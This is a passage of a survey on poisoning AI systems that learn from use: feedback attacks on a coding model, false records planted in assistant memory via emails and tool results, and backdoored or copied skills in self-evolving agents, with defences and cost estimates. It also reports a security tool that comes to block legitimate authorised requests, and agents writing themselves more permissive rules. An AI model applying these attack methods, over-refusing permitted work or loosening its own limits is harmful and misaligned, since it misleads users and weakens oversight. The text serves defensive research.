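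A delay before training would give the company time to look for groups of suspicious accounts. But with a 24-hour delay, Composer's data would be about five versions old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor could keep the data on-policy by holding back the next version as well. This would lengthen the cycle from five hours to 29, so honest users would wait 5.8 times as long for each update. To raise the attacker's cost by the same factor, the screening would have to catch about five in six of the attacker's accounts. Without effective screening, the delay would achieve almost nothing, because a script can easily wait an extra day.

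### Testing how the agent changes

Gates and staged releases test one version at a time. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that developers should also test how a learning system changes as it gains experience. They propose running the system through many sessions in a controlled environment, with simulated users and hostile input. Developers could use the records to train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts the system's behaviour from its current state and its next input. If the forecasts became unreliable, the developer could pause or reverse the learning.

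For a loop like Composer's, such a test could directly measure how much effort an attack takes, which testing a finished version can't do. Cursor could run a copy of the loop with simulated programmers, make a few of them hostile, and count how many false reactions it takes to teach an insecure habit. Repeating the test with a cap on each account or a stricter gate would show how many more false reactions an attacker needs under each defence.

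The simulated programmers have to react as real ones do, but Cursor built its production loop because people are so hard to simulate. Pacchiardi and colleagues also acknowledge that tiny differences in a system's starting state or input may lead to very different behaviour later. The test runs might then miss the path the deployed agent takes.

They suggest research on contractive update rules, which could make long-term behaviour more predictable. An update rule is contractive if two versions of a system become more alike whenever they learn from the same experience. If each update reduced the difference between them by 10%, only 35% of the effect of an earlier poisoning would remain after ten updates and 0.5% after 50. At Composer's pace, 50 updates take less than 11 days. But the system would forget an honest lesson just as fast unless users kept repeating it, and they repeat lessons about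 rare tasks least often.

### Separate models for each customer

Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work. If each organisation had its own model, poisoning one would not affect the others.

An attacker would supply a larger share of the data if each company had a separate model, though. One account would supply 0.0001% of the data for a model shared by a million equally active programmers, but 0.5%, or 5,000 times as much, for the model of a company with 200. A dishonest employee, or someone who has stolen an employee's password, would therefore have far more influence over the company's model.

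Outsiders, however, can no longer take part just by registering accounts. They have to get into the company or influence its programmers' work in some other way, and an attacker who wants to harm many companies has to do this for each one. Losing other companies' data also matters less than the share suggests. If an attack targets code that only one company uses, programmers elsewhere would have had no honest feedback to give on it. In that case, a separate model keeps all the relevant honest feedback and excludes strangers' false feedback.

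The main drawback is slower learning. If a million programmers produce enough data for an update in five hours, 200 would need 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. A company could avoid this delay by starting from a shared model and training only a small adjustment on its own staff's data, but any poisoning of the shared model would still reach every customer.

Separate models also require more testing. If each of 1,000 customers got a new version every five hours, the operator would have to run its evaluation gate 4,800 times a day. It could update each model less often, or run the full tests only on the shared model and a shorter set on each customer's adjustment. The shorter tests would have to cover the code that customer writes, because a poisoned adjustment would do its damage there.

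## Assistants that keep a memory between sessions

When an assistant learns by saving notes instead of changing its weights, a poisoned note usually affects only the person whose assistant saved it. But an attacker no longer has to outweigh thousands of ratings from honest users. A false note about a supplier's bank account, for example, may be the only note on the subject.

### How a record gets into memory

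*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways agents write to memory. An agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing policy, set by its developer, of saving whatever seems useful. It may summarise a long conversation, which developers call compaction, when the session ends or the text no longer fits into the model's input. It may also turn a completed task into a reusable skill.

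A stranger can trigger any of these, because the agent's input mixes the user's words with web pages, emails and files. The model can't reliably identify the source of each piece of text, and most agents don't check a record before storing it.

How much false or unwanted content an assistant saves to memory depends heavily on the model. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated an office assistant that handled payments and contacts for 20 invented companies over 60 sessions. Some of the documents it read contained false details or unwanted standing instructions. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, saved something from all 108 of these documents. Five commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded ones and 53% of those written as plain statements.

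Caution also made some models less useful. Eight of the honest documents included a supplier's payout account. GPT-6 Luna saved none of these accounts, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved three.

### Why agents trust what they retrieve

Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every session, so text from a stranger's web page can reappear where the operator's instructions normally go.

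A record may also no longer show where its content came from by the time the agent retrieves it. Suppose an assistant reads an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks. The assistant may first record that the claim came from an email, but a later summary may include only the new account number. The assistant can see that a web page comes from outside, whereas a note in its memory looks like something it already established. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) is about how outside content comes to look like the user's own history in this way.

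Users are unlikely to notice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that agents can check email on a schedule while the user is away and report only what seems important. They also assume that few people inspect the memory files, which grow too large to read after weeks of use.

### What an attacker needs

Attacks on an agent's memory now require less access. AgentPoison (2024) required direct access to the memory store, while MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary queries to the agent, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls both requirements impractical, because an attacker would need a person's login details to query their personal assistant. This objection is weaker for an agent that shares one memory among many customers, since any customer can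 query the agent.

*Zombie Agents* removed the need for access altogether, because the agent picks up the harmful instruction from a web page during its normal work. Later studies also assume an attacker who controls only outside text. One of these is *MemoryDojo*, in which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source memory systems by adding a harmful passage to a single tool result. The table compares the results.

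| Study | What the attacker supplies | Saved in memory | Changed later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Queries to the agent | Over 95% | Over 70% |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Outside text in one task | 34% | 17% of saved records |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | Outside text in one task | 67% | 65% of saved records |
| Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw | One email | At least 87.5% | 87.5% |
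| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code SDK | One email | At least 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, tuned attack | One passage in a tool result | 77–100% | 30–71% of runs |
| Motwani, no defence | One document per attack | 6–100% | 2–93%, up to 40 sessions later |

The studies used different models and attacks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. According to a later paper cited by TechRadar, MINJA's figures came from idealised conditions.

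Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack gives an average overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, the two agents in Dash and colleagues' study. An attacker would therefore need about eight times as many attempts to succeed against OpenClaw. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from how they write and retrieve memories. The study didn't measure how much useful information OpenClaw failed to remember as a result. One of the attacks that worked better on HERMES was a false record of a past success, as in *MemoryGraft* (2025).

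Zhang and colleagues set the attacker a harder task. The agent had to save the false memory, avoid revealing it in its reply and act on it in a later session, and the attacker had one email and no feedback. They prepared the emails by training a model against a simulated agent. If that preparation costs F, each email costs e and a fraction p of the emails succeed, reaching n victims costs

F + n·e/p

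If an email costs a tenth of a cent, cutting its chance of success, p, from 80% to 8% raises the attacker's cost per victim from about an eighth of a cent to 1.25 cents. A filter that stops nine emails in ten therefore does little to deter an attacker who can profit from any victim, although it protects most users.

### How long a poisoned record lasts

In the simplest of Yang and colleagues' tests, all of an agent's tasks were of one kind, such as banking. An untuned attack changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Tuning the attack for each system raised this to 30–71%.

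Other runs mixed several kinds of task and lasted up to 60 sessions. The effect weakened over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the model's input.

The attack was much less effective when the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. It then affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, though in the worst system 45% of runs still had at least one affected task. In two of the systems, the share of sessions in which the agent retrieved the poison fell by more than 30 percentage points. But when the agent did retrieve it, it was about as likely to act on it as before.

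Harmless records protect an agent because it may retrieve them instead of the poisoned one, so dilution works better for memory than it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments on weights. Dilution probably helps much less when the false record is about a supplier that no other record mentions.

### Corruption without an attacker

Memory can also go wrong without an attack. If a user tells an assistant to move one meeting without checking first, the assistant may record that the user doesn't want to confirm calendar changes, or anything at all.

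Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, built a benchmark to measure this. It contains 70 routine conversations of 24 turns each, in English and Chinese, and 280 copies with one prompt injection added. After each conversation, they examined the changes to OpenClaw's memory files. They gave each changed file a harm score of

w·(a + t + u)/3

and added up the scores. Here a measures how far the change weakens the need for the user's permission, t how far it widens the use of tools, and u how far it lets the agent act unsupervised, each from 0 to 3. The weight w is 3 for the most influential files and 1 for the least, so a single file can score at most 9.

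They also tested a defence, StateGuard, which compares the files before and after each conversation and undoes changes that look risky. In the version shown below, three other models vote on each change.

| Model | Routine chats | Worst injection type | All chats with StateGuard | Harmless changes undone | Risky changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 0.06 | 59% | 5% |
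| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 0.05 | 59% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 | 0.14 | 49% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 | 0.03 | 61% | 4% |

For three of the four models, the worst type of injection added less than half a point to the score for routine chats, so most of the measured harm came from the routine chats themselves.

The score measures what the agent wrote down, not whether it later did anything harmful. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations, and some followed patterns such as gradually reducing the need for confirmation, which may have made the problem look worse. Conversations based on real chat logs produced lower scores, but not zero. When people judged 40 of the changes, the score flagged 87% of those they considered risky, but also many they considered minor.

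StateGuard costs less than half a cent per conversation, but it makes the agent much worse at learning. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, a defence that misses 5% of risky changes and undoes 59% of harmless ones would mean that an attacker needs 20 attempts on average (A) and an honest user needs 2.4 (H), so A/H would be about 8. In practice, a preference that StateGuard rejects once will probably be rejected again, so some users could never teach it to the agent. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user about doubtful changes instead of undoing them.

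### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The best evidence of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its researchers found about 50 different prompts in email traffic meant to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Most were behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking the button also sent the user's own assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

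The senders were real businesses, not criminals, and free tools had made the technique as easy as installing a plugin. Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

In August 2026 TechRadar reported on a threat model from the security company Forcepoint. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan imagines a travel assistant that reads hidden text on a web page, saves a fake support service as the official one, and recommends it a month later when the user's flight is cancelled. Faizan calls the accompanying demonstration a concept, not a full attack. According to TechRadar, researchers have already demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

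Neither Microsoft nor Forcepoint describes a real victim who lost money this way. Forcepoint urges companies to act before attackers exploit such weaknesses "at scale", which implies that they haven't yet done so. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) also presented memory poisoning as a danger that researchers were warning about. But a victim who received bad advice might never connect it with a page the assistant had read weeks earlier.

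### Screening and approving new records

Faizan proposes giving each new memory a risk score before the agent stores it. An instruction to remember something for the future adds 30 points, as does an unfamiliar contact or company. Contradicting an existing memory adds 40, and a sensitive subject such as payments adds 20. The agent can then reject a risky memory, quarantine it or ask the user.

These rules are easy to understand, but they can penalise honest updates more than attacks. If a familiar supplier really changes banks, the update scores 60 because the new details contradict the old ones and concern payments. A false bank account for a supplier whose details the agent never had scores 20, or 50 if the contact is unfamiliar. The source's reputation also counts, but an honest supplier's email may look no more reputable than an attacker's.

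Filters that look for malicious text have a similar problem. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors of prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless text. But it caught just 42.5% of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts or past experience, so an attacker using those would need only about 1.7 times as many attempts as with no detector. Adapting the detector to memory poisoning didn't help. In Motwani's tests, a keyword filter made no difference.

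Asking the user to approve every record would block more attacks, but people tend to stop reading requests that appear constantly. An agent can make fewer requests by saving records without approval and asking only before it uses one for something important.

### Separating facts from permissions

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) labels each record by what kind of statement it is, what its source has the authority to establish and where it applies. Text from an outside document can describe things but can't grant permission, even if worded as a permission. If a web page says that the assistant may send invoices to a certain address, the assistant can remember that the page said so, but that memory doesn't authorise it to send any.

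Since the record stays in memory, the user can still ask what the page said, so this defence inconveniences honest users less than deleting everything doubtful. But a false account number is a description rather than a permission, and the agent might use it in a payment the user requested. The defence must therefore also restrict how the agent uses facts.

### Limiting what a record can authorise

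*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) ties each record's authority to its origin. Information from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action. The agent's own notes can inform an action but not justify it, and untrusted material has no authority. The system sets this label when it writes the record, and no later summary can raise it. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the value it uses came from a trusted source or if independent sources confirm that value. Confirmation by independent sources needs protection against sybil accounts, since an attacker could otherwise supply both the claim and its confirmation.

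When a summary combines several sources, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* applies the rule

authority(claim) ≤ minimum authority of the sources that support it

unless the platform has recorded a specific approval. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a supplier every month, and an email then gives a new account number. A combined note might contain both. The monthly payment keeps the user's authority, while the account number has only the email's. Writing "confirmed by the user" in the note changes nothing, because the system reads the authority from its own records and not from the text.

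*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* presents a design with machine-checked guarantees. According to Motwani, the paper describes the design's core rules in TLA+, a formal language that lets a computer check whether a design can break them. It also reports no successful attacks in tests on eight models.

Such a check enforces the rules for authority but doesn't establish whether a record is true. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, which can still be traced to its source after someone has cancelled the booking. The guarantee also depends on the system identifying the origin correctly. The buttons that Microsoft found submit their text as though the user had typed it. A system that trusted everything in the user's messages would give that text full authority. To avoid this, it would need to treat text pre-filled by a link as coming from outside.

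### What provenance labels cost

Motwani compared three versions of the simulated office assistant. The first had no defence, and the second showed the model each record's source and level of trust. In the third, the software around the model also prevented untrusted records from starting an action, gave details from the user priority over any others, and required the user to confirm an untrusted detail before the agent acted on it. The simulated user approved bad requests 10% of the time. Motwani measured usefulness in separate runs without attacks.

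| Model | Attacks that succeeded: none / labels / enforced | Requests completed correctly without asking: none / labels / enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
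| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but Llama mostly ignored them. Enforcement stopped every attack except those the simulated user approved.

For those four models, enforcement was also less of a burden on users than labels alone. With labels alone, the system could merge a user's statement with an untrusted one and mark the result as untrusted. The user's answers then expired along with the outside material, and cautious models asked for them again. The enforced version never merged users' statements with untrusted ones.

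With enforcement, the user had to spend one exchange with the agent on each honest fact from outside, which the agent then remembered as the user's own. Discarding untrusted material can be far more disruptive. Motwani cites a test by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering records by source cut the agent's legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

Enforcement forces an attacker to plant about 20 times as many documents for each successful attack on Llama. If confirming a fact doubles the effort of teaching it, A/H is about 10. If a careless user approves half the bad requests, attacks succeed 15% of the time and A/H falls to about 3. The attacks weren't adapted to the defence, so these figures probably overstate how well it works. An attacker who knew about the confirmation step would try to make the request look convincing.

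### Expiry, audit and rollback

Motwani's system also deleted untrusted records after 20 sessions. An attacker can get round this by sending the material again. With one session a day, keeping a false record in memory for a year takes about 19 emails instead of one. But an honest supplier has to repeat its details just as often, so expiry alone increases the work for both by the same factor, and A/H is 1. Expiry becomes useful when users can make honest records permanent by confirming them.

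Expiry also has to cover the agent's own notes. When Motwani applied it only to text copied directly from tools, it had no effect on attacks, because the harmful details survived in notes the model had written.

The same problem affects rollback. In Yang and colleagues' tests of tuned attacks, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved poison, depending on the memory system, pulled in at least one copy created after the original. Deleting the original record would have left those copies behind. The problem is worse once an agent has turned its records into skills. In *SkillJack*'s tests, 80% of the attacks that worked through skills still worked after the poisoned records were deleted.

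An agent can remove the copies if every summary keeps a list of the records it came from. The 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* argues that memory systems need to preserve this history when they compress information. Motwani's enforced version could remove everything a malicious source had influenced, if the labels survived the agent's note-taking. But a summary may also contain honest information, and Motwani cites the MemSecBench benchmark, in which repairs often removed harmless memories along with malicious ones. Keeping the sources separate reduces this loss but takes more storage and makes the memory harder to search.

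### Stored text or changed weights

Some safety researchers would prefer agents to learn through stored text rather than by changing their weights, because an owner can inspect and repair text more easily. Most of the defences in this section depend on lessons being stored as text. For example, nobody can label a single lesson in a model's weights as barred from authorising payments. If each user has a separate memory, a successful attack also affects only one person.

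However, text memory is very easy to write to. In *LLM Hypnosis* the attacker supplied 200 ratings to influence a shared model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker needed only one email to influence a personal agent. An attacker could easily send that email to a million people, so separate memories protect users less than they might seem to. Readable records also help little if nobody reads them or if a false one looks like an ordinary fact.

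Freezing the model's weights doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep behaving as it did in tests, either. The agents that Xu and colleagues studied wrote themselves more permissive rules without any change to the model.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that open-ended learning needs changes to the weights. One reason to think so is that a model can use only the notes that fit into its input, and only with the abilities it already has. Reading a book of chess advice doesn't make someone play as well as ten years of practice would. Notes may be enough for an assistant that needs to know a customer's preferences or a company's procedures, but not for one that has to master a new field of science.

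If Byrnes is right, an agent that can keep lessons only as text will be less useful, however good its filters are, because some lessons will be impossible to teach it. A developer could compromise by keeping new lessons as text until someone has checked them, then training the model on those from trustworthy sources. The agent would learn more slowly, and any poisoned lesson that passed the check would end up in the weights.

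## Agents that write their own skills from experience

Some agents store procedures as well as facts. After finishing a task, the agent reviews what it did and how well it went, and works out a rule or procedure. It saves this as a skill, retrieves it for similar tasks and may revise it later. Researchers call such agents self-evolving. An early example, Voyager, built a library of small programs for playing Minecraft.

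In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide this work between two roles, both filled by language models. A solver does a batch of tasks with the current skills, and an evolver then updates the skills from the records of that batch.

Some systems learn separately for each user, while others pool everyone's experience (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026, *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*). In a pooled system, one user's tasks can change how the agent works for everyone else.

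### Lessons that hold for only one task

Suppose an agent books a beach holiday without checking the forecast, and a hurricane ruins the trip. The agent should learn to check the weather before booking beach holidays. If it saves this as a rule for all bookings, it will also check the forecast before booking a flight to an indoor meeting that the traveller has to attend anyway. *SkillPoison* (2026) notes that a successful experience establishes only that the behaviour was valid under the conditions of that task.

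The weather example comes from *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which turns this kind of mistake into an attack. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't see the agent's instructions or edit its memory. This user submits ten cases, each built around a method that works in that case but rarely in others, and exaggerates the danger of doing anything else. The agent itself then writes the bad rule. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the agent wrongly applied the rule to 59% of later maths questions, 52% of medical questions and 72% of tasks that used tools. The maths accuracy of the newer GPT-5.4, running in OpenClaw, fell from 98.9% to 28.6%.

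Wang and colleagues also had a language model audit the inputs and memories for harmful or false content. In maths, the audit cut the success rates of four rival attacks to below 15%, but the team's attack still succeeded 40% of the time because each of its cases looked correct on its own.

The attack worked best when the attacker's cases made up the whole batch the agent reflected on, and poorly when most of the batch was ordinary. A developer can therefore make the attack harder by mixing many users' tasks before the agent draws lessons from them, but the agent then has to wait for enough tasks to arrive.

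### Harmless lessons that do harm together

*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who gives the agent a series of innocent tasks and can read the lessons it draws from them. Each task and lesson is meant to pass inspection on its own, but together they cover the parts of a harmful request. The attacker makes that request in a new session once the agent has learned enough.

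In tests on two self-evolving systems, each running GPT-5-mini or the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, the agent complied with 86% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 62% under the best rival attack. Most of the effect came from the lessons. On one benchmark, Llama complied with about 89% of requests after the full attack, but with only 26–31% when it received the same final wording without the lessons.

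Inspecting lessons one at a time adds little to the effort required of an attacker who spreads a harmful behaviour over several harmless-looking lessons. If a filter stops 90% of plainly harmful lessons and 1% of harmless-looking ones, an attacker who puts everything into one harmful lesson needs ten attempts on average, while one who spreads it over five harmless-looking lessons needs about five. If the filter improves to stop 99% of plainly harmful lessons, the first attacker needs 100 attempts on average and the second still needs about five.

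Spreading an attack across several lessons also makes it fragile. Yan and colleagues found that success was limited when the agent kept only a few of the lessons, and rose fastest as the set neared completion. Suppose an attack needs all five lessons and the agent randomly discards a fifth of everything it learns. All five survive 33% of the time, so the attacker needs about three times as many attempts (A). Honest users need 1.25 times as many (H), so A/H is about 2.4.

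However, an attacker who can see which lessons survived can replace the missing ones. When Yan and colleagues' attacker had to choose all the tasks in advance, its success rate with Llama fell from about 89% to 64%. Hiding the stored lessons from users might therefore mean that an attacker needs about 1.4 times as many attempts, but honest users could no longer check what their agent had learned.

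### How a suspicious record becomes an ordinary-looking skill

Converting a record into a skill can also hide plainly harmful behaviour. In *SkillJack*, the attacker can add a task record to the material an agent learns from, but can't edit the skill library directly. The researchers gave 65 poisoned records to two systems that write skills. For the first system, a language-model judge flagged 98.5% of the records but only 11.4% of the skills written from them. For the second, it flagged 100% of the records and 44% of the skills.

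The new skills' innocent names and descriptions seem to make the judge less likely to flag them. In a sample of 30 skills from the first system, the judge flagged 37% when it was given only the contents and 10% when it was also given the name and description. A developer could easily make use of this by giving the judge only the contents.

On tasks the attacker was targeting, the first system selected a harmful skill 56% of the time and the second 89%. These rates don't measure how often the selected skills did harm. Because 305 of the 356 skills in the first library and all 30 in the second were poisoned, we can also infer little from them about an attacker who gets only a few skills into a large library. The finding that 80% of such attacks survive the deletion of their source records comes from only 25 tasks, of which ten triggered a harmful skill before the deletion and eight afterwards.

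### Agents that copy harmful skills

Coding agents often read other people's skills before writing their own. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a few harmful skills in a shared library and has no other access. The agent reads the attacker's skill as an example, copies the harmful part into a new skill, then saves and runs the new skill without ever running the original.

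Wu and colleagues planted eight harmful skills among 232 ordinary ones and gave six models 153 programming tasks. The agent wrote a new harmful skill in 20–42% of the tasks, depending on the model. The planted skills were designed to encourage copying, but even when they weren't, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the harmful code in 11% of tasks.

With that model, one planted skill infected 19.6% of tasks, eight infected 41.8% and sixteen only 43.1%, so capping the number of skills each account can publish would achieve little. The number of ordinary skills mattered more. When Wu and colleagues cut these from 232 to 64, the rate rose to 60% because the planted skills had less competition.

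Copies can outlive the originals, because the agent may later read its own harmful skill and copy it again. Wu and colleagues model this like an epidemic. Each harmful skill leads on average to

ρ = c·q·φ

new ones in the next round, where q is how often the agent retrieves it, c the probability of copying it each time and φ the share of new skills that stay in the library. If c is 0.5, q is 4 and φ is 0.6, then ρ is 1.2 and the number of harmful skills grows about 2.5-fold in five rounds. If the agent retrieves each skill only twice per round, ρ is 0.6 and the number falls by 92%.

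To test this, they removed the planted skills after the first round and replaced half of the library in each round with skills the agent had just written. Three of the six models kept writing harmful skills. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, 68% of tasks still produced one in the fifth round. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied the most at first but soon recovered, because its skills were too specialised for the agent to retrieve them on other tasks. General skills spread harm more easily, but they also help honest users most.

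### How success changes with the number of poisoned tasks

Lin and colleagues tested an attack that plants a backdoor in an agent's skills by adding poisoned tasks, with reference answers, to those the agent learns from. They varied the number of poisoned tasks, using 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The attack generally succeeded more often with more poisoned tasks, while the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

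At the standard budget of 20, the backdoor worked in 79.6% of tasks containing the cue, averaged over four self-evolving systems and three sets of tasks. In these tests, the backdoor only added something to an otherwise normal answer. Making the agent answer wrongly was harder, with success rates of 34–80%.

The attacker's 20 tasks made up about 30% of the material the agent learned from, because there were only 40 or 50 honest tasks. The number of honest tasks stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned tasks or their share matters more. Earlier studies of poisoned ratings had the same problem. An attacker targeting a service that learns from thousands of tasks a day might need far more than 20 poisoned tasks, or only slightly more.

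The attacker also has to prepare. Lin and colleagues improved their tasks by testing them on a copy of the system, which took about 30 complete runs of the learning process. When the copy used a different model from the victim's, the attack's success rate still averaged 84.6% in the settings they tried. This preparation takes a lot of work, but the attacker can do it once and reuse the result against everyone who runs the same software.

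Luo and colleagues' attack needs no rehearsal and no control over the reference answers. They reported average success rates of 46–71%, depending on the model and system. In Lin and colleagues' tests, its success rate averaged 37.6% and ranged from 0% to 97%, so an attacker who skips the rehearsal can't be sure the attack will work.

### Testing and checking new skills

The most direct way to catch a lesson that holds in only one situation is to try it in others. Wang and colleagues had the agent look for a wider range of cases before saving a rule and, as a separate defence, had several agents debate each rule. The table compares both defences with others that researchers have measured.

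| Defence | Study | Success without it | Success with it | Measured cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for more cases | Wang and colleagues | 52–72% | 27–46% | None reported |
| Debate between agents | Wang and colleagues | 52–72% | 21–31% | None reported |
| Judge reviews new skills | *SkillJack*, first system | 56% | 7% (1 of 15 tasks) | None reported |
| Monitor blocks risky actions | *SkillJack*, first system | 56% | 0% (0 of 15 tasks) | None reported |
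| Warning against suspicious copying | Wu and colleagues | 20–42% | Under 2% | No significant loss in completed tasks |

Debate more than halves the harm done by the same ten cases, but it takes extra computing and could reject honest lessons about unusual situations.

Testing on fresh tasks catches a harmful skill only if the tests include the conditions under which the skill does harm. One of the systems that Lin and colleagues attacked accepts a change only if it doesn't lower the score on separate test tasks. The backdoor still worked in 67–100% of tasks with the cue, because the system's ordinary test tasks didn't contain the cue.

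A library of 1,000 skills contains about eight trillion sets of five, too many to test. But an agent retrieves only a few skills for each task, so a check at retrieval would have to examine just one set. Yan and colleagues argue for assessing the cumulative effect of lessons, but they tested no defence, and nobody seems to have measured how well a check at retrieval would work.

*SkillJack* recommends checking again whenever the agent converts material from one form to another. The judge's high detection rate on raw records suggests that the first check should come before any conversion. An early check would catch records of plainly harmful behaviour, but not the locally correct cases in Wang and colleagues' attack.

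Adding checks doesn't always help. In *SkillJack*'s first system, the monitor alone stopped every attack in 15 tasks, but the monitor and judge together let two through. The judge had removed some skills, so the agent chose others whose actions the monitor's fixed rules didn't cover. The difference could also be chance, since zero successful attacks in 15 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 20%. In the second system, 85% of attacks still succeeded against the original monitor. After seeing the failures, the researchers added rules that reduced the success rate to 20%, or 5% with the judge.

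Wu and colleagues' warning, a short addition to the agent's standing instructions, tells the agent to distrust any text in a retrieved skill that says copying is required. The warning still worked when the attacker changed the wording or disguised the harmful part, but it also reduced the copying of harmless helper code by up to 11.7 percentage points. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) proposes similar instructions to ignore a retrieved skill that conflicts with safety rules or the user's wishes. Such instructions are easy to add, but they depend on the model obeying them.

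Ordinary security tools did much worse. A code scanner flagged all eight planted skills, but it flagged only a quarter of them after a one-line change. A prompt-injection detector flagged all eight too, but it also flagged 47% of the harmless skills in the library.

### Revoking a skill with its sources

To clean up after an attack, the developer has to know which skills came from the attacker's material. *SkillJack* proposes that every skill carry a record of its sources, so that withdrawing a source triggers the review or removal of every skill derived from it. The researchers didn't build or test this system.

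For strict revocation, the record would have to include the skills an agent read as well as the tasks it learned from. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such revocation could discard many harmless skills. In their main test, the agent had a planted skill in view during 78% of tasks, but copied it in only 26–53% of those cases. Revoking everything written with a planted skill in view would therefore discard 78% of the new skills, about half to three quarters of them harmless.

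A developer could rebuild the discarded skills from the remaining sources, or have someone review them first. Both options take time, and a reviewer would see the same innocent-looking names that helped mislead *SkillJack*'s judge.

### Holding skills back

The alternative is to keep new skills out of other tasks until they are trusted. Wu and colleagues propose a library that lets the agent retrieve only skills signed by a trusted curator. They prove that if nobody can forge a signature, a harmful skill written by the agent has almost no chance of spreading, whichever model the agent uses. The attacker can still do harm through a skill that the curator signs by mistake, and the agent can still run a harmful skill once, during the task in which the skill is written.

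Requiring a review of each skill before an agent can reuse it limits self-evolution a great deal. If a company's agents write 150 skills a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 25 hours of work a day.

An agent could also require support from several independent experiences before turning a lesson into a skill. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) argues more generally that a system should check where experience came from, and whether it is relevant, before making it a lasting skill. Requiring independent support should work well against accidental mistakes, because unrelated users rarely run into the same odd case.

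Requiring support from several users works less well against an attacker with several accounts. If a lesson needs support from three users and honest users meet that kind of task once a week, they wait three weeks instead of one. The attacker needs three accounts instead of one, so A/H is 1. The rule is worthwhile only if accounts are expensive or the system can detect that one person controls all three. The rule also prevents the agent from learning anything that only one customer needs, unless that customer has a private library.

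### A defence that learns to block honest work

Security tools that write their own rules can make the same mistake as the agent that checked the weather too often. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* tested one such tool, Self-Evolving Defense, in a simulated workplace chat service. After a single real attack, the tool may write a rule that forbids every action of that kind, even when an authorised user requests it.

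Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests of that kind. Afterwards it completed only 18 (36%). In a second set of runs, it completed 52% after the attack. The attack did not affect unrelated work, and the original attack failed in all 60 later attempts. A developer who measured only how many attacks succeeded would conclude that the tool was working perfectly and miss the drop in completed legitimate requests.

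One attack was enough, and repeating it made no difference. Ordinary use later raised the success rate on legitimate requests to about 60–65%, but the bad rule stayed in memory. All five attempts to corrupt the tool more directly, for example with forged evidence of harm, failed.

The defensive tool can learn from an attack only after the attack has succeeded once. Three recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, ignored the injected instructions, so the tool had nothing to learn from. Making the agent harder to deceive therefore also protects the tool, which learns from the agent's mistakes.

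The researchers tried two remedies. The first gives the tool a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack, as an example of what the rule should still allow. The second generates eight legitimate requests, checks whether the proposed rule would block them, and sends the rule back for rewriting, up to twice, if it is too broad.

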